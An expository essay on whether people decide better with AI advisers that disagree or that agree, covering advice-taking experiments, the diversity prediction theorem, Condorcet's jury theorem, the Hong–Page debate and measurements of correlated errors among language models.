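# Diversity versus consensus among AI advisers: which leads to better human decisions

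## The question and the argument for diverse advisers

People who face a hard decision often consult more than one adviser. Patients get a second opinion, and journal editors send a manuscript to several reviewers. Now that many companies offer AI systems to the public, a person can also put one question to several systems and see whether they agree. The practical question is whether people decide better with advisers that differ or with advisers that agree. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have each studied part of it.

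A patient uploads a scan to three AI systems to find out whether it shows a tumour. All three might find no tumour, or two might find none while the third reports one. If the systems disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong, though not which. If they agree, she gets no such warning, even though all three could be wrong. According to the argument for diverse advisers, she will do better over many such questions with systems that can disagree, even though she would probably prefer matching answers.

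Patients already do something close to this. In a survey of the American public in February and March 2026 by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 41 per cent of those who use AI for health information (13 per cent of the public) had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Scientific American reports that researchers suggest patients who consult chatbots get a "second opinion" from a different model. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has an experimental feature, Model Council, that runs one question through research agents using OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, keeps both reports, and summarises where they agree and differ. Users can then choose between the reports or combine them "with higher confidence".

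The patient is the decision-maker, meaning that she receives the advice and gives the final answer. The three systems are her advisers, and they form a panel because she consults them on the same question. There is consensus when every adviser on a panel gives the same answer, whether or not they have talked to each other.

### How researchers measure the use of advice

Most of the experimental evidence comes from one set-up, the judge-advisor system, which psychologists devised in the 1990s to study advice between people. The participant, in the role of judge, answers a question alone, sees what one or more advisers answered, and then either keeps or changes the first answer. The experimenter compares the participant's answers before and after the advice to measure its effect.

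With numerical questions, the experimenter can express the change in a participant's answer as a share of the distance from the first guess to the advice. If a participant first guesses 100, learns that the adviser's guess is 130 and settles on 110, the advice has a weight of (110 − 100) / (130 − 100), or one third. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found that people making estimates move on average about a third of the way towards the adviser. In choices between two options, where a participant can only switch or stay, they found weaker evidence that people favour their own view.

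Researchers studying AI adopted the same design, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that such studies surged around 2020. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of those papers, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice.

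Two kinds of failure matter in these experiments, overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). *Show me the evidence* (2026) illustrates overreliance with a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates underreliance with a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, possibly causing a death.

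The definitions get awkward when the person and the adviser already agree. Suppose the patient believed from the start that she had no tumour, the adviser also finds none, and both are wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts this as overreliance, since she ends up with the same wrong answer as the adviser, and a newer one that leaves the case out, since she might have given that answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the newer idea into a formula:

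γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H]

Here a is the final choice, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the human's. Reliance, γ, is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two recommendations differ. It is undefined when they are the same.

When a participant's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes. If the advice is right, switching to it is correct reliance and keeping the first answer is underreliance. If the advice is wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. When a panel splits two to one, any final answer agrees with at least one adviser, so applying these categories requires a rule for which answer counts as the advice. The natural choice is the majority's answer.

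The accuracy of people's decisions does not by itself show whether they rely on an AI system well. A participant who copies every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will score 90 per cent but repeat all of its errors. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them advice also changes how closely they follow it. In several of the laboratory studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, participants who had not made a first estimate finished closer to the advice. The patient with the scan has no training in reading one and probably has no first answer, so these two-step experiments may well understate how far she would follow her advisers. But she does resemble the usual participants, who were lay people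 or crowd workers in 20 of the papers in Raees and Papangelis's review. The results are therefore a weaker guide to what a radiologist would do.

### Three things called diversity

"Diverse advisers" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Error diversity is the degree to which advisers are wrong on different questions, or wrong in different directions. It describes a panel's record over many questions, so no one can observe it in a single set of answers. Its opposite is error correlation, the tendency of advisers to be wrong together.

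Spread is how much the advisers' answers to one question differ. Three matching answers have no spread, and a two-against-one split has some. The patient sees the spread immediately.

Advisers can also reach the same answer for different reasons. All three systems might report a tumour, one because a mass has an irregular edge, another because the mass has grown since an earlier scan, and the third because of a smudge that the scanner left on the image. The smudge isn't evidence of a tumour, so the patient has two grounds for worry rather than three. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes decisions from reasoning in this way in a study of how people choose among AI advisers, some of which share the person's conclusion and some the person's values. It also cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less once they agreed with its conclusion. If the same is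 true of panels, people will tend to miss differences in reasoning when the answers match. Reading the advisers' reasons won't reliably solve this because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, an AI system's explanation can oversimplify or misdescribe how the system reached its answer.

Error diversity and spread are the pair most easily confused. Imagine two panels, A–B–C and D–E–F, that read the same six scans:

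| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Scan 5 | Scan 6 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 5 |
| Adviser B | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | 5 |
| Adviser C | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | 5 |
| Majority of A, B, C | right | right | right | right | right | right | 6 |
| Adviser D | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 5 |
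| Adviser E | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 5 |
| Adviser F | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 2 |
| Majority of D, E, F | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | 5 |

A, B and C never make the same mistake, and they agree on scans 4, 5 and 6. D and E give identical answers throughout, so their panel splits on scans 2, 3 and 4 only because F is inaccurate. Each panel is unanimous three times and divided three times, so someone who saw only how often the advisers agreed could not tell the panels apart. Yet the majority of A, B and C is more accurate than any of its members, while the majority of D, E and F is no more accurate than D alone, and all three are wrong on scan 1. A real patient has even less to go on, because she has only one scan, one set of answers and no answer key.

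### Galton's ox

The best-known evidence for error diversity comes from a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards, leaving 787 guesses from butchers and farmers as well as people with no special knowledge of cattle. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) gives the median guess as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, a difference of less than 1 per cent. Galton thought the result reflected better on democratic judgement than one might have expected.

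The crowd did a little better than Galton thought. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found some small mistakes. The median guess was 1,208 lb, but the mean of all 787 guesses was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's weight. Half of the competitors missed by 35 lb or more.

This is the standard example of the wisdom of crowds. Guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so the average ends up nearer the truth than most of the individual guesses. The exact hit on a single ox was partly luck. Two features of the competition also matter for applying it to AI. First, each competitor filled in a separate card, and Galton remarked that no oratory had swayed them. Second, no competitor had to look through the 787 cards and make a decision, because Galton combined the guesses himself by a fixed rule, which is what aggregation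 means. The patient has to weigh the three answers on her screen herself.

### The argument and its rival

The argument for giving a person diverse AI advisers starts from the ox and then goes a good deal further. It has four premises:

1. Advisers that err differently give a better combined answer.
2. AI advisers do err differently.
3. The pattern of agreement among them shows how far to trust the answer in this particular case.
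4. People read that pattern well.

The claim about combined answers is the oldest. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) attribute the benefit of several advisers to two mechanisms. The first is error cancellation, as in the ox example, and the second is information diversity, in which advisers who draw on different sources can correct one another's biases. Both work best when the advisers are independent. The claim also depends on the advisers' skill, a condition that the mathematics of combining opinions makes precise. For example, F errs on scans that D and E get right, and contributes nothing.

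Whether AI advisers make different errors is an empirical question about the available systems. Tsuchiya and Baba give the usual argument that they do, which is that developers train models on different data with different algorithms, so the models have distinct strengths and biases. This argument is sound but incomplete. Systems from rival companies may also have learned from much of the same text, so using advisers from different companies does not guarantee different errors.

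Three copies of one system that always answer alike will agree on every scan, so their consensus is no stronger evidence than a single answer. Consensus among advisers that often err separately is much better evidence, because they would make the same mistake only by coincidence. The patient therefore needs to know something about how the systems fail before she can judge how much to trust three matching answers.

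The argument assumes that people read the pattern well, a psychological claim that one could doubt while accepting the rest. Tsuchiya and Baba's survey of earlier research gives some grounds for doubt. People like to pick among opinions, but they rarely do better by picking than by taking a simple average. They also tend to conform, moving towards a majority because it is a majority, even when it is wrong.

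How many of the argument's four claims must be true depends on who combines the answers. If a hospital ran each scan through three systems and acted on the majority answer, only the claims about combined answers and about AI errors would have to be true. All four must be true for someone who uses a tool like Model Council and treats agreement as a reason for confidence.

The case for advisers that agree is simpler. Consensus is clear, easy to act on and usually right if the advisers are competent. Disagreement leaves the decision to a person who asked for advice because she could not solve the problem herself. Tsuchiya and Baba note that disagreement sometimes improves accuracy, but can also lower confidence, weaken trust and create confusion. People who move only a third of the way towards advice are often giving good advice too little weight. Consensus could help correct this, since Kämmer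 and colleagues list agreement between advisers among the things that make people use advice more.

The six scans show how consensus could lead to better decisions. Suppose the patient follows A, B and C when they are unanimous and guesses, with even odds of being right, when they split. She gets scans 4, 5 and 6 right and, on average, one and a half of the other three, or four and a half out of six. Three copies of D would always agree, so she would follow them every time and get five right. She could get all six right by siding with the majority of A, B and C, but she does worse than with D because she disregards their advice when they split.

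The copies of D also have a drawback that doesn't show up in a count of right answers. On scan 1 they would have given her the same wrong answer three times, and nothing in their answers would have suggested that she should check. A split at least gives her a reason to take the scan to a radiologist. If she does, the disagreement has been useful even though it left her unable to decide.

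## Why advisers that err differently give a better combined answer

An exact formula gives the gain from averaging any set of numerical opinions, whether they are the guesses of the ox's weight at Plymouth or estimates from AI systems. A decision-maker who picks one answer and drops the rest, as many people prefer to do, gets none of that gain.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose a traveller asks three AI systems how many minutes a drive will take, and plans around the average of their answers. Let t be the true time, xᵢ the answer from adviser i, and m the average answer. Each adviser's error is the distance from the answer to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

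xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(xᵢ − t)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average this equation over all the advisers. The middle term drops out, because the distances xᵢ − m are positive for answers above the average and negative for answers below it, and they always sum to zero. The last term is the same for every adviser, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Rearranging what remains gives the theorem:

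(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the advisers' average answer equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their answers, a measure of spread. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this equation for groups of neural networks in the mid-1990s, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and Page (2007) named it the diversity prediction theorem in *Making the Difference*. It also holds when some advisers count for more than others, as long as the weights sum to one; *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a line-by-line proof.

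Page's example is the 2005 draft of the National Football League, in which American football teams take turns picking new players. Seven experts predicted when each of the top dozen players would be picked. Their total squared errors ranged from 75 for the best expert to 235 for the worst, with an average of 137.3. The variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had a total squared error of 137.3 − 102.9 = 34.4, less than half the best expert's. An average doesn't always beat the best member of a group, but by the theorem its squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree.

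Three possible panels for the traveller, whose drive in fact takes 100 minutes, show how the terms interact:

| Answers | Average answer | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 95, 125 | 103.3 | 250 | 238.9 | 11.1 |
| 110, 112, 114 | 112 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 120, 150, 180 | 150 | 3,100 | 600 | 2,500 |

The systems that answer 110, 112 and 114 are individually more accurate, by average squared error, than those that answer 90, 95 and 125. But the average of their answers is 12 minutes out, compared with just over 3 minutes for the less accurate trio. The answers 120, 150 and 180 have the largest variance in the table but by far the worst average, because their variance of 600 is small compared with their average squared error of 3,100.

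### Answers on both sides of the truth

Of the three panels, only the one with estimates of 90, 95 and 125 brackets the truth, meaning that at least one estimate is too low and at least one is too high. When opinions bracket the truth, averaging them cancels some of the error.

If the correct answer is 100 minutes, advisers who answer 90, 95 and 125 miss by 13.3 minutes on average, but the average of their answers misses by only 3.3 because their errors partly cancel. Advisers who answer 120, 150 and 180 miss by 50 minutes on average, and the average of their answers also misses by 50. When all the advisers err on the same side, no errors cancel, so averaging their answers gives an error equal to their average error.

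Yet the theorem still gives a reduction of 600 for this panel, because squaring makes a large miss count for much more than a small one. A traveller who followed one of the three systems at random would have a one in three chance of planning for 180 minutes, and averaging removes that risk. So averaging protects against the worst adviser on a panel even without bracketing, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the advisers share. The traveller can't tell from the answers alone whether they share one, because the average of 120, 150 and 180 would have been exactly right for a drive of 150 minutes.

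### Majority votes

Yes-or-no answers such as "tumour" and "no tumour" can't be usefully averaged, so the usual way to combine them is a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed the accuracy of majority voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that every adviser has the same probability p of being right and that their errors are independent, meaning that one adviser's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

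If three advisers are each independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right with a probability of 0.784. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) and the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five such advisers the probability is 0.837, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows.

Two advisers who join a panel with an odd number of members can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote. Both newcomers must be right to overturn a wrong majority, and both must be wrong to overturn a correct one. If each adviser is independently right with probability p, the chance of correcting a wrong majority is proportional to (1 − p)p², and the chance of overturning a correct one is proportional to p(1 − p)². When p is 70 per cent, corrections outnumber harmful reversals by seven to three.

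By the same arithmetic, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate when each adviser is right less than 50 per cent of the time. A single adviser who is right 40 per cent of the time does better than a majority of three such advisers (35.2 per cent), which does better than a majority of five (31.7 per cent). This matters for AI systems because one with a good overall record can still do worse than a coin toss on a particular kind of question.

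Suppose one scan in five shows an unusual type of tumour, and each system is right on 80 per cent of ordinary scans but only 30 per cent of the unusual ones. Each system is then right 70 per cent of the time overall, like the advisers above. A majority of three is right 76 per cent of the time and a majority of five 78.6 per cent. But adding systems also makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the unusual scans, so accuracy peaks at about 80.7 per cent with 13 systems and then falls towards 80 per cent, the share of scans that are ordinary.

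### How many advisers a panel is worth

Advisers that do poorly on the same questions have correlated errors. For numerical answers, a short calculation shows how many independent advisers would do as well as a panel of correlated ones.

Let there be n advisers whose errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ². Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two advisers. If r is 0, one adviser's error gives no clue to another's, and if r is 1 they always make the same error. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, which average rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

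σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For k independent advisers the variance of the average error is σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of advisers:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

In 1985, the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler studied advisers whose errors are correlated. Nine advisers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. As advisers are added, their equivalent in independent advisers approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.5 no number of advisers is worth more than two independent ones.

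| Average error correlation (r) | 3 advisers are worth | 9 advisers are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When r is high, adding a less correlated adviser helps much more than adding another of the same kind. At a correlation of 0.5, going from eight advisers to nine raises the effective number of advisers by about 0.02. Replacing all nine with two equally accurate but independent advisers would raise it from 1.8 to 2.

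The formula can overstate the panel's accuracy because it assumes errors that average out to zero, which leaves out any bias the advisers share. If every system underestimates traffic and gives times that are on average 10 minutes too short, consulting more systems won't remove that error. The formula applies to averages and is only a rough guide to majority votes. Using it also requires estimating r by testing the advisers on questions with known answers.

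### What happens when an adviser joins

Page concluded from the theorem that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability", and called this a mathematical fact. Diversity, measured as the variance of the answers, does carry the same weight in the equation as average error. But the equation is an identity, true of any set of numbers, and the same answers determine both terms, so a new adviser can raise the variance and the average error at once. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a panel should add diversity.

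The average of the three systems that answered 110, 112 and 114 for the 100-minute drive had a squared error of 144. If a fourth, less accurate system joins them and answers 130, the panel becomes more diverse, and the variance rises from 2.7 to 62.8. But the average squared error rises more, from 146.7 to 335, so the squared error of the combined answer almost doubles, to 272.3. If the fourth system answers 70 instead, it is just as inaccurate, and the average squared error is again 335. But the variance rises to 332.8, so the squared error of the combined answer falls to 2.3.

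Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that greater disagreement improves the combined answer as long as the individual errors don't increase, and they tested one way of producing it. They trained five identical networks to reproduce a simple function from 200 examples, withholding different examples from each network. With fewer examples, each network was less accurate, but they expected the added disagreement to more than make up for this. Over 12 runs, withholding 40 examples from each network gave the same combined error as withholding none. In other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes lowered the combined error and sometimes raised it. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) accordingly treats diversity and average error as a trade-off.

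Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses Page of a basic mathematical error and argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. The roles are asymmetric because the variance of the advisers' answers can't exceed their average squared error; otherwise the combined answer's squared error would be negative. A panel whose members are all exactly right has no variance, while a panel with a large variance must include members who are badly wrong. More accurate advisers can therefore bring the combined error to zero without diversity, but diversity can only remove errors that the advisers have already made.

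Diversity matters most when choosing among advisers of similar ability, because their average error then changes little whichever ones are on the panel. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five similarly accurate AI models forecast 113 yes-or-no events from a 2025 tournament, such as whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July. Four were general-purpose models from different companies (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was an open model that the researchers had trained to forecast. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, the five scored within a few points of each other.

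The researchers then combined five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and tried all 101 ways of dividing them among the models. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination of the rest. Removing Grok 4 made the best score about 1.7 points worse, and removing the specially trained model made it about 0.6 points worse. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made a difference of less than 0.1 points, because either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'.

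These are small differences on 113 questions. Aitchison and colleagues also picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, and they trust the ranking more than the sizes of the gaps. Still, the ranking is what we would expect from the theorem.

The simplest form of the theorem covers squared error, but the tournament used a logarithmic score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to other ways of scoring errors, but the right way to combine the answers depends on the score and need not be a plain average. Forecasts of a single event also never bracket the outcome, because if the event happens, the perfect forecast is 100 per cent and nobody can forecast more than that. On any one question, the gain from averaging is therefore like that in the 120, 150, 180 example, and comes from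 making the confidently wrong forecasts less extreme.

### Hong and Page's claim that diversity beats ability

The diversity prediction theorem applies to people or systems that each give a number. A better-known and more contentious argument concerns groups that search for a solution together. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claimed that a randomly chosen group can do better than a group of the best individuals. They summarized this as "diversity trumps ability".

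Their main evidence was a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100, with high values standing for good solutions. Each problem solver was a program with three step sizes, for example 1, 4 and 11. Starting from some point, this program checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same with four steps and eleven steps, and keeps cycling through the three until none leads to a higher value. In a group, the next program starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no program can find a higher value.

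Hong and Page ranked all possible programs by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten drawn at random. With step sizes of up to 12, the ten best reached an average value of 92.56 over 50 trials, and the ten random programs reached 94.53. With step sizes of up to 20, the gap widened, with the best programs averaging 93.52 and the random ones 96.08. The best programs tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random group's diversity also had to make up for only a small difference in ability. In the one run for which Hong and Page reported individual scores, the best program scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3.

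They added a theorem which assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some solver can find an improvement, and that one solver is uniquely the best. If a large enough population of solvers meets these conditions, then with probability one there are group sizes at which a random group outperforms a group of the best solvers. Page later compared the certainty of this result to that of Pythagoras's theorem.

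In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Thompson attacked both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson gave a counterexample showing that the theorem was false as stated, because it needed the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. With that assumption, Thompson argued, the theorem is true but trivial. Suppose there are six different solvers, and someone picks a group of 50 by rolling a die 50 times. The group will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If someone instead rolls the die 10,000 times and keeps the best 50 solvers, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The random group does better because it includes every solver, while the other group has only copies of one. The result is no use to an employer, who can't hire 50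 copies of the same applicant.

Thompson argued that Hong and Page's simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had long known about. If diversity explained the simulation's results, the most diverse groups should do best. Thompson assembled groups of ten with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

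*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes the replies to Thompson's critique. Page showed in 2015 that the missing assumption was easy to work around, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other objections did little to undermine how political theorists had used the result. Grim and colleagues also reran the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. They found that a suitable kind of diversity does explain the result, contrary to Thompson's claim that randomness explains it. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares step sizes position by position, so it rates the programs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they use the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those groups significantly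 outperformed random ones.

Grim and colleagues found a more serious limitation. The values around the circle are random, so a program that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" programs were just the luckiest, and few people would call an adviser an expert for being lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring points more alike, programs that did well on one problem tended to do well on others, and beyond a certain smoothness the group of the best programs beat the random group. The advantage was slight (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting), and random groups regained the lead when programs could choose from a wider range of step sizes. Picking the best performers worked better relative to picking at random when groups were smaller, which matters for someone who plans to consult three AI systems rather than ten.

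Later work offers little support for the 2004 claim as a general rule. Romaniega removes the copies from the theorem, changes other assumptions to allow what he considers a fair comparison, and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability matters more for hard technical problems.

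Even if the claim held for group search, it would apply to few panels of AI advisers. Every program in the simulation can tell whether a new point is better than the current one, so a bad suggestion does no harm. A programmer who asks several AI systems to fix a bug can likewise run each fix and keep the one that works. The patient with the scan can't check the answers, so a bad one still counts in the vote.

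### When one good adviser is better

Suppose the traveller has one system that is better than the rest. Let its typical error be 10 minutes (strictly, the square root of its average squared error), and let a second system have a typical error s times as large. If the errors of both average out to zero and have a correlation of r, the average of the two answers beats the better system alone only when:

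s² + 2rs < 3

If the two systems' errors are uncorrelated, averaging their answers is more accurate than using the first system alone as long as the second's typical error is below about 17 minutes. That limit falls to 13 minutes at a correlation of 0.5 and to 11 at 0.8. A less accurate adviser's errors therefore have to be quite independent of the other's for giving it equal weight to improve the answer.

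For yes-or-no questions, the gap in skill can be even harder to make up. It takes a majority vote of nine independent advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, to barely outdo a single adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. If two of the 70 per cent advisers join the 90 per cent adviser and the three decide by majority, the panel is right 86.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 90 per cent adviser alone. With two independent 80 per cent advisers instead, the panel would be right 92.8 per cent of the time.

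Giving the best adviser more weight avoids the loss. Suppose a tumour and no tumour were equally likely beforehand. If the 90 per cent adviser then reports a tumour and both 70 per cent advisers report none, the probability of a tumour is still 62 per cent. The best rule for that panel is therefore to ignore the other two advisers. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise found that the best weight for a network can be zero, because it is either too inaccurate or too similar to the rest.

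All of this requires knowing which adviser is best. A patient who knows should follow that adviser and be right 90 per cent of the time. If she doesn't know which of her three systems is best, following the majority gives her an 86.8 per cent chance of a right answer, compared with 76.7 per cent if she picks one at random.

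## How different the errors of AI systems are

A majority of the patient's three systems is right 86.8 per cent of the time only if the systems err independently. If the two weaker ones always made the same mistakes, they would outvote the best one whenever it disagreed with them, and the majority would be right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers test which case is closer to the truth by giving many AI systems the same questions and comparing their answers with an answer key.

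### Why disagreement rates mislead

The simplest measure is how often two systems give different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports this for two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 subjects) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Pairs of models that each scored above 60 per cent disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32 per cent of the GPQA questions. Because the models ran with fixed prompts and no random variation, Yang and Wang conclude that equally accurate models get different questions wrong.

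These rates of disagreement are lower than they would be if the models were independent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If two independent models each scored 70 per cent on such questions and picked their wrong answers at random, they would both be right on 49 per cent, give the same wrong answer on 1 per cent and disagree on the other 50 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, they would still disagree on about 36 per cent.

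Unequal skill also creates disagreement. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and one that is right 60 per cent of the time must disagree on at least 30 per cent of questions, even if the weaker model repeats every mistake that the stronger one makes. The same pair also looks more diverse on a test with more options, because two wrong advisers always agree on a yes-or-no question but can choose different wrong answers when there are ten options.

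Researchers therefore usually compare errors instead of answers. If e₁ and e₂ are two systems' error rates, the correlation between their errors is:

φ = (P(both wrong) − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Averaged over all the pairs on a panel, φ serves as the r in the formula for the effective number of advisers.

Two systems' errors can be positively correlated merely because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all scans are easy and half are hard, and each system is right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 45 per cent of the hard ones. Even if the systems err independently within each group, both will be wrong on about 15 per cent of all scans, compared with 9 per cent for fully independent systems with the same overall accuracy. The correlation between their errors is 0.30, although the only thing the systems share is that they are less accurate on the same scans.

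Someone investigating whether two systems inherited a flaw from the same training data should correct for difficulty. The patient shouldn't, because she doesn't know whether her scan is a hard one, and it makes no difference to her why the systems fail together. A majority of three such systems would be right 70.9 per cent of the time, barely better than one system alone.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, also warn against inferring accuracy from the 16 to 38 per cent figures. They suggest comparing how often a real panel splits with how often equally accurate, independent advisers would. If the real panel splits less often, and neither easy questions nor unequal skill explain the difference, that is evidence that its advisers are not independent.

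One of Yang and Wang's examples shows how advisers can disagree and still share an error. They had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, then used the grades to estimate the programme's effect. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, but human graders' scores gave 0.44. If the human figure is right, all eight estimates were too low.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On average, pairs of models matched 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched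 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Some of this overlap in errors would occur even among independent models, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a few pairs of models agreed suspiciously often. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

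Models from the same company matched more often than others of similar accuracy, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. This weakens the argument for diverse advisers, because people naturally consult the best systems. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the effect, since the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

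### Nine judges worth two

AI developers often use a panel of models, known as judges, to grade or label text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

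The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks and simulated how accurate the majority would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently:

| Task | Effective number of judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
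|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI replies | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was no real improvement on the best judge in any of the four tasks. It would still have helped someone who didn't know which judge was best, because its accuracy in the main test was 4.5 percentage points higher than the nine judges' average of 67.5 per cent.

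Many of the sentence pairs are arguably ambiguous. If the judges all read "contradiction" a little more broadly than most people do, Kohli's method counts a shared convention as a shared error. Half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine judges got wrong came from wrongly answering "contradiction". This is less of a concern for the choice between two AI replies, which has a more definite answer key and gave the lowest effective number of all.

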